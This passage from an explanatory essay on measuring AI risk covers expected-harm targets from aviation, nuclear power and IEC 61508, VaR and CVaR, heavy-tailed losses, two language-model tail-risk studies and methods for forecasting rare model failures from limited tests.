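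Someone who defines safety as low risk can also justify fitting the lifeboats, by including the chance of a mistake in the risk calculation. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000, they cost $1 billion per expected life saved. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the ship has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the cost falls to about $10 million per life. This reply is weak because no record supports the 1 in 100 figure. Both sides can recommend the same ship, but a buyer given only a single figure for R could not see how much of it was guesswork.

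### Numerical targets in established fields

Several industries have used numerical targets for decades. The table gives commonly quoted figures, which count different things over different amounts of exposure.

| Field | What the figure counts | Exposure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic safety devices (IEC 61508, strictest level) | Dangerous failures of one safety function that operates rarely | Each demand | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
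| Electronic safety devices (same level) | Dangerous failures of one safety function that operates continuously | Each hour | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| Civil aviation | Occurrences of one type of catastrophic failure | Each flight hour | 1 in a billion |
| American nuclear power | Accidents that damage the reactor core | Each reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| British workplaces | Death of an individual worker | Each year | 1 in 1,000 |
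| Dutch hazardous sites | Accidents that kill at least 100 people | Each site-year | 1 in 10 million |

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four *safety integrity levels*, each ten times stricter than the one below. Suppose a reactor would explode once in ten years without the valve system, and its owner accepts one explosion in 50,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. The level limits only how often the system fails. The owner accounts for the severity of an explosion earlier, when deciding how many to accept.

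The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible types of catastrophic system failure and divided the rate equally among them to get that figure. The limit can sound stricter than it is because it applies to each type separately. If every type occurred at its limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about five such accidents.

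In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead compared reactors with everyday dangers. Its goal is for a reactor to add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that an average person living within a mile already faces. It set a similar goal for cancer deaths within ten miles. The limit on core damage in the table is a practical substitute for these goals, since engineers can estimate the chance of core damage without predicting the weather or the speed of an evacuation.

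Regulators concerned about large accidents use *frequency-severity curves*, which plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. The sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … is the expected number of deaths a year, so the curve gives R and also shows how the total divides between small and large accidents. The Dutch limit is F(N) ≤ 0.001/N² for N ≥ 10, so the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10. If a unit of severity were one death, B would exceed this limit by a factor of about 250 billion. The limit would not apply to A, because none of its accidents kills ten people, and a separate limit on individual risk would have to cover it.

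British law also requires employers to make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*. In a 1949 case about a mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's safety regulator normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers have to keep looking for worthwhile precautions. Under this rule, the email company couldn't stop looking just because the filter had brought its expected harm below $25,000.

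Not all risk analysts trust these methods. Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists several myths of the field, including that risk equals expected value, that acceptance criteria help achieve a high standard of safety, and that cost-benefit analysis can verify whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

Even a sound risk figure needs a unit of exposure, such as a year or a flight. *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at about 1 in 15,000 a year, and cites an old estimate for a group of airlines of 1 in 4.5 million per flight. At those rates, someone would have to take about 300 flights a year to face the same yearly risk. Comparing one long drive with one flight requires the risk per trip for both, which the yearly road figure doesn't provide.

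### What the sum leaves out

Adding up harms ignores who suffers them. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 compared with 10 for releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to the repairman. Limits on individual risk are meant to prevent such unfairness, but here both options exceed the British limits, which regulators wrote for normal operation, not emergencies.

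Fairness between groups raises a similar problem, because total expected harm can hide differences between them. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest capping the expected harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, at 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. But a developer could meet this cap by making the system worse for everyone else, so it works only alongside a limit on the total.

The sum also needs a single unit. *Definitions and Terminology* allows risk to be a list instead, with separate entries for deaths, damaged property and extinct species. With a list, we don't have to put a price on a life, but we can't rank two systems unless one is at least as good as the other on every entry.

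Another objection is that the sum treats many small harms as equal to one disaster. Hansson accepts the sum where large numbers make the average reliable. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year. He then compares a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first choice has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know which will kill fewer people on this one occasion. He sees no compelling reason to follow the average when such a case is considered alone.

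The same is true of system B. Someone who runs one copy for ten years has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no harm, and otherwise sees at least 500,000 units. They will never see a year with the average harm of 500 units. A government that oversees thousands of independent systems like B has a better reason to use the average. Hansson agrees that grouping decisions helps, though no group is large enough to average out a nuclear war. He also notes that the choice of group can affect priorities. For example, protecting workers from radiation may rank differently among radiation problems than among workplace problems.

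Estimates of expected harm also rely on frequencies staying the same. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, so engineers who assumed unchanged driving would have overestimated the benefit. A developer who updates an AI model every month has a related problem, because last year's failures came from a different model.

Some frequencies are too small to observe even if they are stable. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says that studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10 per cent or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an extra risk of 1 in 100 can therefore go unnoticed. Yet most proposals treat a lethal risk as a concern once it reaches 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. A regulator who waits for visible deaths could miss a risk 1,000 or 10,000 times greater than these limits allow. Hansson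 suggests safety factors as one way to protect against risks too small to detect.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson extends her objection to fault trees in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Engineers developed most of their tools 50 to 70 years ago, for machines whose parts wore out or broke. Software, however, usually causes a loss by doing what its developers intended, in a situation they had not understood. Multiplying component failure rates can't reveal an accident in which every component works.

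Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and produced gas. Liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, so an automatic system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators did not know how fast the temperature was rising, thought the restart was going too slowly, and added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded even though the protective devices had all worked as designed.

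Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, rather than by probability and severity. In her method, STPA, engineers first identify the losses to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Finally, they work out why a person or a program might give such a command.

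Leveson reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant, where one expert team used STPA and another used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. Before the system went into operation, the HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, and found the flaw with less than half the people and time. This is encouraging, but it is one plant and one accident, and Leveson calls for more comparisons. Both methods are ways of finding hazards, so the comparison is little evidence on whether engineers should attach probabilities to the hazards they find.

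Probabilistic risk analysts can reply that their methods cover more than broken parts. The Reactor Safety Study included operator errors and failures with a common cause. An analyst can add "the software closes the flare at the wrong moment" to a fault tree and estimate its probability by judgement. Ezell and colleagues defend a similar approach for terrorism. Analysts could also use STPA to find scenarios and then rank them by probability. A company with 436 possible actions and money for 50 cannot choose among them without some ranking.

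This reply works only for scenarios that someone has thought of. At Moerdijk, an analyst who shared the general belief about the catalyst would have given the reaction a probability close to zero, and the resulting figure for R would have been precise but wrong. Software standards partly reflect this limit. For design errors in software, aviation regulators and IEC 61508 require stricter development and checking for more critical functions instead of relying on a measured failure rate.

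Yet the Moerdijk accident also shows the value of keeping records. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the original tests. Leveson notes that the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. An analyst who had counted those incidents would have had evidence that the probability was not zero, and an engineer using STPA would have had a reason to retest the catalyst.

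## Risk measures from the average to the worst case

Several risk measures lie between the average of a system's possible years, which a safety goal uses, and the worst of those years, which the minimax rule uses. Most come from finance, where banks have to decide how much money to hold against a bad year.

Let L be the harm that a system causes in a year. The *mean* of L is its expected harm, and the *maximum loss* is the largest value that L can take. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the loss that L does not exceed with probability α. More exactly,

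VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of years. Its exact definition is the average of VaR over all levels above α:

CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

If we order a very large number of possible years from least to most harmful, VaR at 0.95 is the loss in the year 95 per cent of the way along, and CVaR at 0.95 is the average loss across that year and all the more harmful ones. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes VaR as the smallest loss in the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, mean excess loss or tail VaR.

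System A causes 1,000 units of harm every year, so all four measures equal 1,000. System B causes no harm in 999 years out of 1,000, so its VaR is zero at every level up to and including 0.999. Its disaster causes 500,000 units of harm, which adds 0.001 × 500,000 = 500 to the CVaR integral, so its CVaR is 500/(1 − α) for α up to 0.999. Above 0.999, both VaR and CVaR are 500,000.

| Measure of yearly harm | System A | System B |
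|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,000 | 500 |
| VaR at 0.95, 0.99 or 0.999 | 1,000 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| CVaR at 0.999 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Maximum loss | 1,000 | 500,000 |

By CVaR, B is better than A below α = 0.5 and worse above it. By VaR, B looks perfect even at 0.999, and would still do so if its disaster were a thousand times larger. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, so a buyer who insists on a low CVaR also gets a low VaR. A low VaR doesn't guarantee a low CVaR, as the example of B shows.

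VaR can also jump when α changes only slightly. B's VaR goes from zero to 500,000 as soon as α passes 0.999, so two regulators who choose 0.999 and 0.9991 would judge the same system very differently. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR changes continuously with α for any distribution of losses.

The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. If we measure harm per task instead of per year, a randomly chosen task causes A's small harm with probability 1 in 1,000 and B's disaster with probability 1 in a billion. CVaR at 0.95 is then 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B, so B is better, although it was ten times worse when measured per year. A's thousand small harms are spread evenly over the year and always add up to the same total, whereas B's disaster falls entirely on one task. Measured per task, B remains better until α reaches 0.9995.

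### A shortcut that fails for System B

Many writers define CVaR more simply, as the mean loss given a loss at or above VaR. The two definitions agree when no single loss value has a positive probability, but they differ for B. B's VaR at 0.95 is zero and no year's loss is below zero, so the simpler definition averages over all years. It gives B's ordinary mean, 500, instead of the correct 10,000. A buyer who used it at α = 0.95 would choose B over A and believe they had accounted for the tail.

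Replacing "at or above" with "above" causes the opposite error. Only the disaster years lie above zero, so this version gives 500,000 at every level up to 0.999.

The worst 5 per cent of B's years consist of the 0.1 per cent with a disaster and another 4.9 per cent with no harm. Their average is

(0.001 × 500,000 + 0.049 × 0)/0.05 = 10,000.

The harmless years have a total probability of 0.999, which the calculation has to split, with 0.95 outside the tail and 0.049 inside it. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, give the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses above it. For B at 0.95, the weights are 0.98 on zero and 0.02 on 500,000. Calculations for AI systems are likely to need the same kind of split, because most tasks cause no harm.

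Another formula avoids the difficulty and is convenient to compute. For any threshold s, it takes the average amount by which losses exceed s (counting the excess as zero for smaller losses), divides it by 1 − α and adds s. The lowest total over all values of s is CVaR, and VaR is a value of s that achieves it. For B at α = 0.95, s = 0 gives 500/0.05 = 10,000, while s = 100 gives 100 + 499.9/0.05 = 10,098. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this method to calculate VaR and minimise CVaR at the same time.

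### CVaR as a limited adversary

CVaR also has a *dual form*, which describes it without mentioning a tail. Suppose that an adversary wants to make the expected loss as high as possible by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. They may multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/(1 − α), and the probabilities must still add up to 1. If outcome i has loss x_i and probability p_i, and the adversary changes that probability to q_i, then

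CVaR_α = max of (q_1 x_1 + … + q_n x_n), where every q_i ≤ p_i/(1 − α).

At α = 0.95, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to 20. For B, the adversary raises the chance of disaster from 0.001 to 0.02, which leaves 0.98 for the harmless outcome. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000, the same as before. The adversary can't change A's expected loss, because A has only one outcome.

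The two descriptions agree because the adversary does best by raising the worst outcome's probability to its limit, then the next worst's, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. Each new probability is 1/(1 − α) times the old one, so they add up to 1 when the old probabilities of these outcomes total 1 − α. These outcomes are therefore the worst 1 − α share.

For example, suppose a system causes no harm in 90 per cent of years, 1,000 units in 9.9 per cent and 500,000 units in 0.1 per cent. At α = 0.95 the adversary can multiply each probability by up to 20, so they raise the probability of the worst outcome to 2 per cent. The same factor would raise the middle outcome to 198 per cent, but only 98 per cent remains, so the adversary assigns all of it to that outcome. The expected loss is 10,000 + 980 = 10,980. Averaging the worst 5 per cent directly gives (500 + 49)/0.05, which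 is also 10,980.

One measure can therefore cover the range from a safety goal to a security goal. At α = 0 the limit is 1, so the adversary can't raise any probability, and can't lower any either because the total would fall below 1. CVaR is then the ordinary mean, which is the quantity in a safety goal. As α approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, so the adversary can eventually make any outcome with a nonzero probability certain. CVaR then approaches the maximum loss, which is the worst case in a security goal. For B this happens at α = 0.999, where the adversary can multiply the disaster's probability by 1,000 and make it certain.

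We can compare this adversary with the attacker in the section on security goals, who controlled one task with probability q in a given year and so raised the chance of B's disaster to 0.001 + 0.999q. At α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double the original chance of 0.001. This corresponds to a q of about 0.001, which is also where the ranking of A and B reversed in the earlier calculation. At α = 0.95, the adversary corresponds to a q of about 0.019, or one attack in roughly 53 years.

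Real attackers don't face the same limit as the adversary in the dual form. That adversary can only multiply the probabilities of outcomes, so the harm it can do depends on how likely an outcome was to begin with. Suppose the disaster in B had a chance of 1 in a million a year. At α = 0.95, the adversary could raise this to at most 20 in a million, but an attacker who knows how to trigger the disaster could cause it just as easily as in the original B.

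An attacker can also create outcomes that had a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 20. In ordinary use, A always causes 1,000 units of harm, so its CVaR is 1,000 at every level. But an attacker who controls k tasks can raise its loss to as much as 1,000 + k, so even the maximum loss in the table understates the harm this attacker can cause. The minimax rule takes the maximum loss over the attacks in a threat model, while CVaR with α near 1 takes it over the outcomes that ordinary use could produce.

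An analyst can reduce this gap by adding the attacks to the list of outcomes, each with some probability above zero. At α = 0.95, though, the result depends heavily on the probabilities the analyst picks, so the analyst still has to estimate q. As α approaches 1, those probabilities matter less, and the result depends mainly on which attacks the analyst thought of.

### Coherence and diversification

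*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four desirable properties for a risk measure and calls any measure that has them all *coherent*. Three are easy to accept, at least at first sight. If one system never causes more harm than another, its risk should be no higher. If every possible loss doubles, so should the risk. If every outcome gets worse by the same fixed amount, the risk should rise by that amount.

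The fourth property is *subadditivity*, which means that the risk of two systems together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. VaR does not always have this property, so it can be higher when risks are spread out.

Suppose the company with the email assistant can store its customers' mailboxes with one outside provider or split them equally between two. Each provider has a 4 per cent chance of a break-in each year, independent of the other. A break-in costs $2 million if the provider holds all the mailboxes and $1 million if it holds half.

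| | One provider | Two providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing $2 million | 4% | 0.16% |
| VaR at 0.95 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | $1,600,000 | $1,032,000 |

Using two providers makes the largest loss 25 times less likely, with no change in the expected loss. But it raises the chance of any loss to more than 5 per cent, so VaR at 0.95 rises from zero to $1 million. A manager with a VaR limit would therefore keep all the mailboxes with one provider. CVaR falls by about a third, which favours the safer arrangement of two providers.

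A regulator who adds up the VaRs of separate operators can make a similar mistake. Each of 52 independent copies of B has a VaR of zero at 0.95, so the sum is zero. But the chance of at least one disaster among them is 5.07 per cent, so the group's VaR is 500,000. The CVaRs add up to 520,000, slightly more than the group's CVaR of about 513,000. Because CVaR is subadditive, the sum is never less than the group's CVaR.

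Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR, under the integral definition, is coherent for every distribution with a finite expected loss. The shortcut can break subadditivity. Coherence is a good reason to avoid VaR, but it isn't a basis for choosing α, because the mean and the maximum loss are coherent too.

Artzner and colleagues also show that *scenario-based* methods can produce every coherent measure. Such a method takes the highest expected loss over a set of possible probability assignments. For the mean, the set contains only the analyst's own estimates. For the maximum loss it contains every assignment, and for CVaR those that the limited adversary could produce. Brown and Cox's robust optimisation has the same form, with a set based on what the attacker may have found out. This seems a better way to represent an attacker than a uniform limit of 20.

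The rule about doubling does not always hold. For the firm in the first section, a loss of 1,000 is a nuisance and a loss of 500,000 means bankruptcy, so multiplying every loss by 500 makes its situation more than 500 times worse. The firm could measure severity by the effect on its own survival instead of in units of harm, but then the two systems' severities would no longer be 1 and 500,000.

### Heavy tails

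The largest possible loss in System B is 500,000. For many real hazards, nobody knows the largest possible loss, and the sizes of losses may follow a *power law*. The chance of a loss greater than x is then proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power, so it falls much more slowly as x grows than it would under a bell curve. Such a distribution has a *heavy tail*.

Consider the power law

P(L > x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1.

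The probability that a loss exceeds x is 1/x for x of at least 1, so one loss in ten is greater than 10 and one in a hundred is greater than 100. The density is 1/x², so the mean is the integral of x × 1/x² = 1/x from 1 to infinity. Losses between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the mean. Losses between 10 and 100 contribute the same amount, because they are ten times as large and a tenth as common, and so does every further factor of ten. The total grows without limit, so the mean is infinite even though every individual loss is finite.

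VaR is still finite for this distribution, at 20 for the 0.95 level, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. CVaR is infinite at every level, because the average loss in the tail is infinite wherever the tail begins. Acerbi and Tasche's proofs don't apply here, since they assume a finite expected loss. A safety goal of the form R ≤ R* is then impossible to meet for any finite R*.

In practice, losses have a limit. An insurer can't pay out more than the total of its policies, and an accident can't kill more people than are alive. If we cap the losses described above at M, so that anything larger counts as M, the mean becomes 1 + ln M. This is about 14 with a cap of 500,000 and about 23 with a cap of 5 billion, so overestimating the cap by a factor of 10,000 would raise the mean by only about 65%.

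This depends on how heavy the tail is. If P(L > x) is 1/√x, the mean loss capped at M is 2√M − 1, which is about 1,400 for a cap of 500,000 and about 141,000 for a cap of 5 billion. A safety goal is again possible in principle, but whether the system meets it depends almost entirely on the largest loss the analyst thinks possible, which nobody has seen.

The cap also depends on whose losses we count. If a company has $100 million in assets and its system could do $10 billion of damage, the company can lose at most $100 million, and its victims bear the rest. The company's CVaR could therefore look acceptable even though society's would be too high.

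Heavy tails also limit how much expected harm developers can prevent by fixing problems as they appear. Suppose they eliminate every loss below 1,000, and losses are capped at 500,000. With the 1/√x tail, this prevents 97 per cent of incidents but only about 2 per cent of expected harm. With the 1/x tail, it prevents 99.9 per cent of incidents and about half of expected harm. A steady fall in incidents is therefore weak evidence that expected harm is falling if large losses have different causes from small ones. It is better evidence if they share causes, because the same repairs would then prevent some of the large losses too.

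### Tail measures for language models

Researchers have begun to apply CVaR to language models. Some use it to compare finished models, and others to train them.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and collected one response per prompt from each model. Three language models served as judges and rated each response, with its source hidden, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judges' ratings into a score h between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm, then added up −ln(1 − h) over the four. A response with 0.5 on all four gets a total of 2.8, and one with 0.9 on all four gets 9.2. A model's CVaR at 0.95 is its average total on its worst 5 per cent of prompts, about 46 prompts.

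The table gives the results for eight of the models. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Mean | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

In the results of Abhishek and colleagues, models whose means are within 10 per cent of each other differ in CVaR by at most about 13 per cent (gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large). The pairs that differ twofold in CVaR also differ widely in their means. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail.

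The mean and CVaR also rank the models almost identically, putting 54 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. The exception is Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose 95 per cent intervals for CVaR overlap (3.15 to 3.83 and 3.30 to 4.25). The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat are seventh and eighth on both measures, and the interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero, although the paper gives them as an example of a decision that CVaR would reverse.

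So a buyer who looked only at the means would have chosen nearly the same models. The tail can still matter in other cases. The worst 46 answers to 901 prompts are a mild tail, and a test of this size would almost certainly miss a failure as rare as B's, which happens once in a billion tasks. Abhishek and colleagues use the shortcut definition of CVaR, but this makes little difference here. About 5.1 per cent of responses were at or above the threshold, so there can't have been many ties.

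The scale of the scores is a more serious problem. Abhishek and colleagues describe the scores as ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates more harm but not how much more. Means and CVaRs depend on the size of those differences. The researchers also calculated CVaR on a combined harm score between 0 and 1, before taking logarithms. This score puts the responses in the same order, but the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a CVaR of 0.77 and the worst, Llama 3.1 405B, has 0.998. The worst model therefore looks 1.3 times as bad as the best, compared with five times as bad on the logarithmic scale.

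Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Leaving out any one judge changed the ranking only slightly or not at all. Low scores could also reflect refusals to answer, which the study doesn't separate from good answers.

Developers usually train a language model to increase its average score from a *reward model*, a second model that rates responses. Good responses can then make up for occasional terrible ones. Earlier researchers instead trained models to improve the average over the worst share of responses, but each model had a fixed α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose α the user can change at any time. Their α is the worst share, so their 0.1 is 0.9 in the notation used here. The results below are given by worst share.

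Liu and colleagues' method uses the formula with the threshold s. For each prompt and chosen share, a small network predicts the threshold that separates the worst responses from the rest. Training then adjusts both the threshold and the model, and responses below the threshold count for more when the chosen share is small. To let the user choose the share, they add five sets of changes to some of the model's parameters, and another small network mixes these sets according to that choice. This adds about 1 per cent to the size of the model.

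They trained it on the worst 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of responses, then tested it on the shares in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and others used models with up to 8 billion. The next table shows scores from the harmful-response test, where higher is safer.

| Version of Pythia-70M | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% of responses |
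|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed, trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed, trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed, trained on exactly the share in the test | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did almost as well as separate models trained for each share, which was the main aim. Whether users need the adjustment is less clear. The fixed model trained on the worst 10 per cent beat the one trained on the worst 90 per cent in both columns and came close to the best score in each. A test of toxic language gave a similar result. A developer who cared only about these scores could use the strictest setting for everything.

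A third test, in which the model completed film reviews and got higher scores for positive ones, did show a trade-off. On the worst 20 per cent of responses, the model trained on the worst 10 per cent scored 0.66 and the model trained on the worst 90 per cent scored 0.29. On the worst 80 per cent, they scored 0.79 and 0.89 respectively. Scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the difference on the worst 80 per cent could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues expect that too much caution would make models less helpful or less varied. That would be a better reason for an adjustable setting, but the scores in these tests don't measure helpfulness or variety. They also used automatic scoring in all their tests and recommend that people check the results.

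The two studies measure different tails. Abhishek and colleagues take one response to each prompt and look at the worst prompts. Liu and colleagues take many responses to each prompt, look at the worst of those, and then average over the prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always leads to a disastrous answer. Liu and colleagues' measure gives that prompt a weight of 1 in 1,000 however strict the setting, so an attacker who knew the prompt could exploit a model with excellent scores. Abhishek and colleagues' measure would give it up to 20 times as much weight, but only if it was among the 901 prompts in the test.

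Liu and colleagues don't say how a developer should choose α. They found no generally accepted method in any field that uses CVaR. In most fields, people follow a regulation or try several values to see how the answer changes, and studies of energy systems often use the worst 1 to 10 per cent. One could also infer α from choices people have made. Liu and colleagues also worry that users could pick a lenient setting to weaken a model's safeguards. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend that developers allow only a tested range of settings and record what users choose.

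In the dual form, choosing α = 0.95 means preparing for the possibility that the worst outcomes are up to 20 times as likely as estimated. A rough judgement is enough to choose between A and B. A buyer should choose A if they want protection against the possibility that B's disaster is more than twice as likely as its supplier claims.

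## Estimating the probability of rare harm

System B's disaster happens about once in a billion tasks. A thousand copies handle that many tasks a year between them, and the chance of at least one disaster among them is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent.

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), while deployed models answer billions a day. So developers have to estimate the probability of failures that most likely won't appear in their tests.

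### What clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If each test fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that a failure has a probability below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Showing B's one in a billion per task would take about three billion tests, or 3,000 years of B's normal work. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

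The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If p were above 3/n, fewer than one test run in twenty would find no harm. The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on what the developer knew beforehand.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the email company makes three million test emails by rewording 30,000 originals a hundred times each. If all the versions of an email tend to pass or fail together, the three million tests provide little more evidence than 30,000 independent tests would, and the bound is closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in a million.

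Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. To confirm a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, they would need three billion hours of testing without one, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could confirm such low failure rates for software. They also considered the popular approach of having separate teams write several versions of a program, but this does not avoid the problem. Three versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses would all fail together only once in a billion uses if their failures were independent, but nobody can test for independence at such low rates either.

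Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical software often needs to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. The industry never fully resolved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level, even though, according to another part, such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

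In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

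These figures assume that each test yields only a pass or a fail. Language model researchers can often make better estimates, because they can measure how close the model came to failing.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a thousand refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use five steps to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future queries, based on a much smaller set of m test queries.

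1. Draw the m test queries from the same distribution as the future ones, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. About i/(m + 1) of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
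5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert this back into a probability.

The straight line in step 4 comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 3/4. The riskiest query's forecast elicitation probability is about 0.6 per cent among 10,000 queries, 2 per cent among 100,000 and 5 per cent among a million.

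The combined risk from all the queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even if every p is low. Jones and colleagues estimate this risk by drawing many values of p from the test results and the extended line.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used up to 1,000 of these to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

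Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecast was right three times out of four about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

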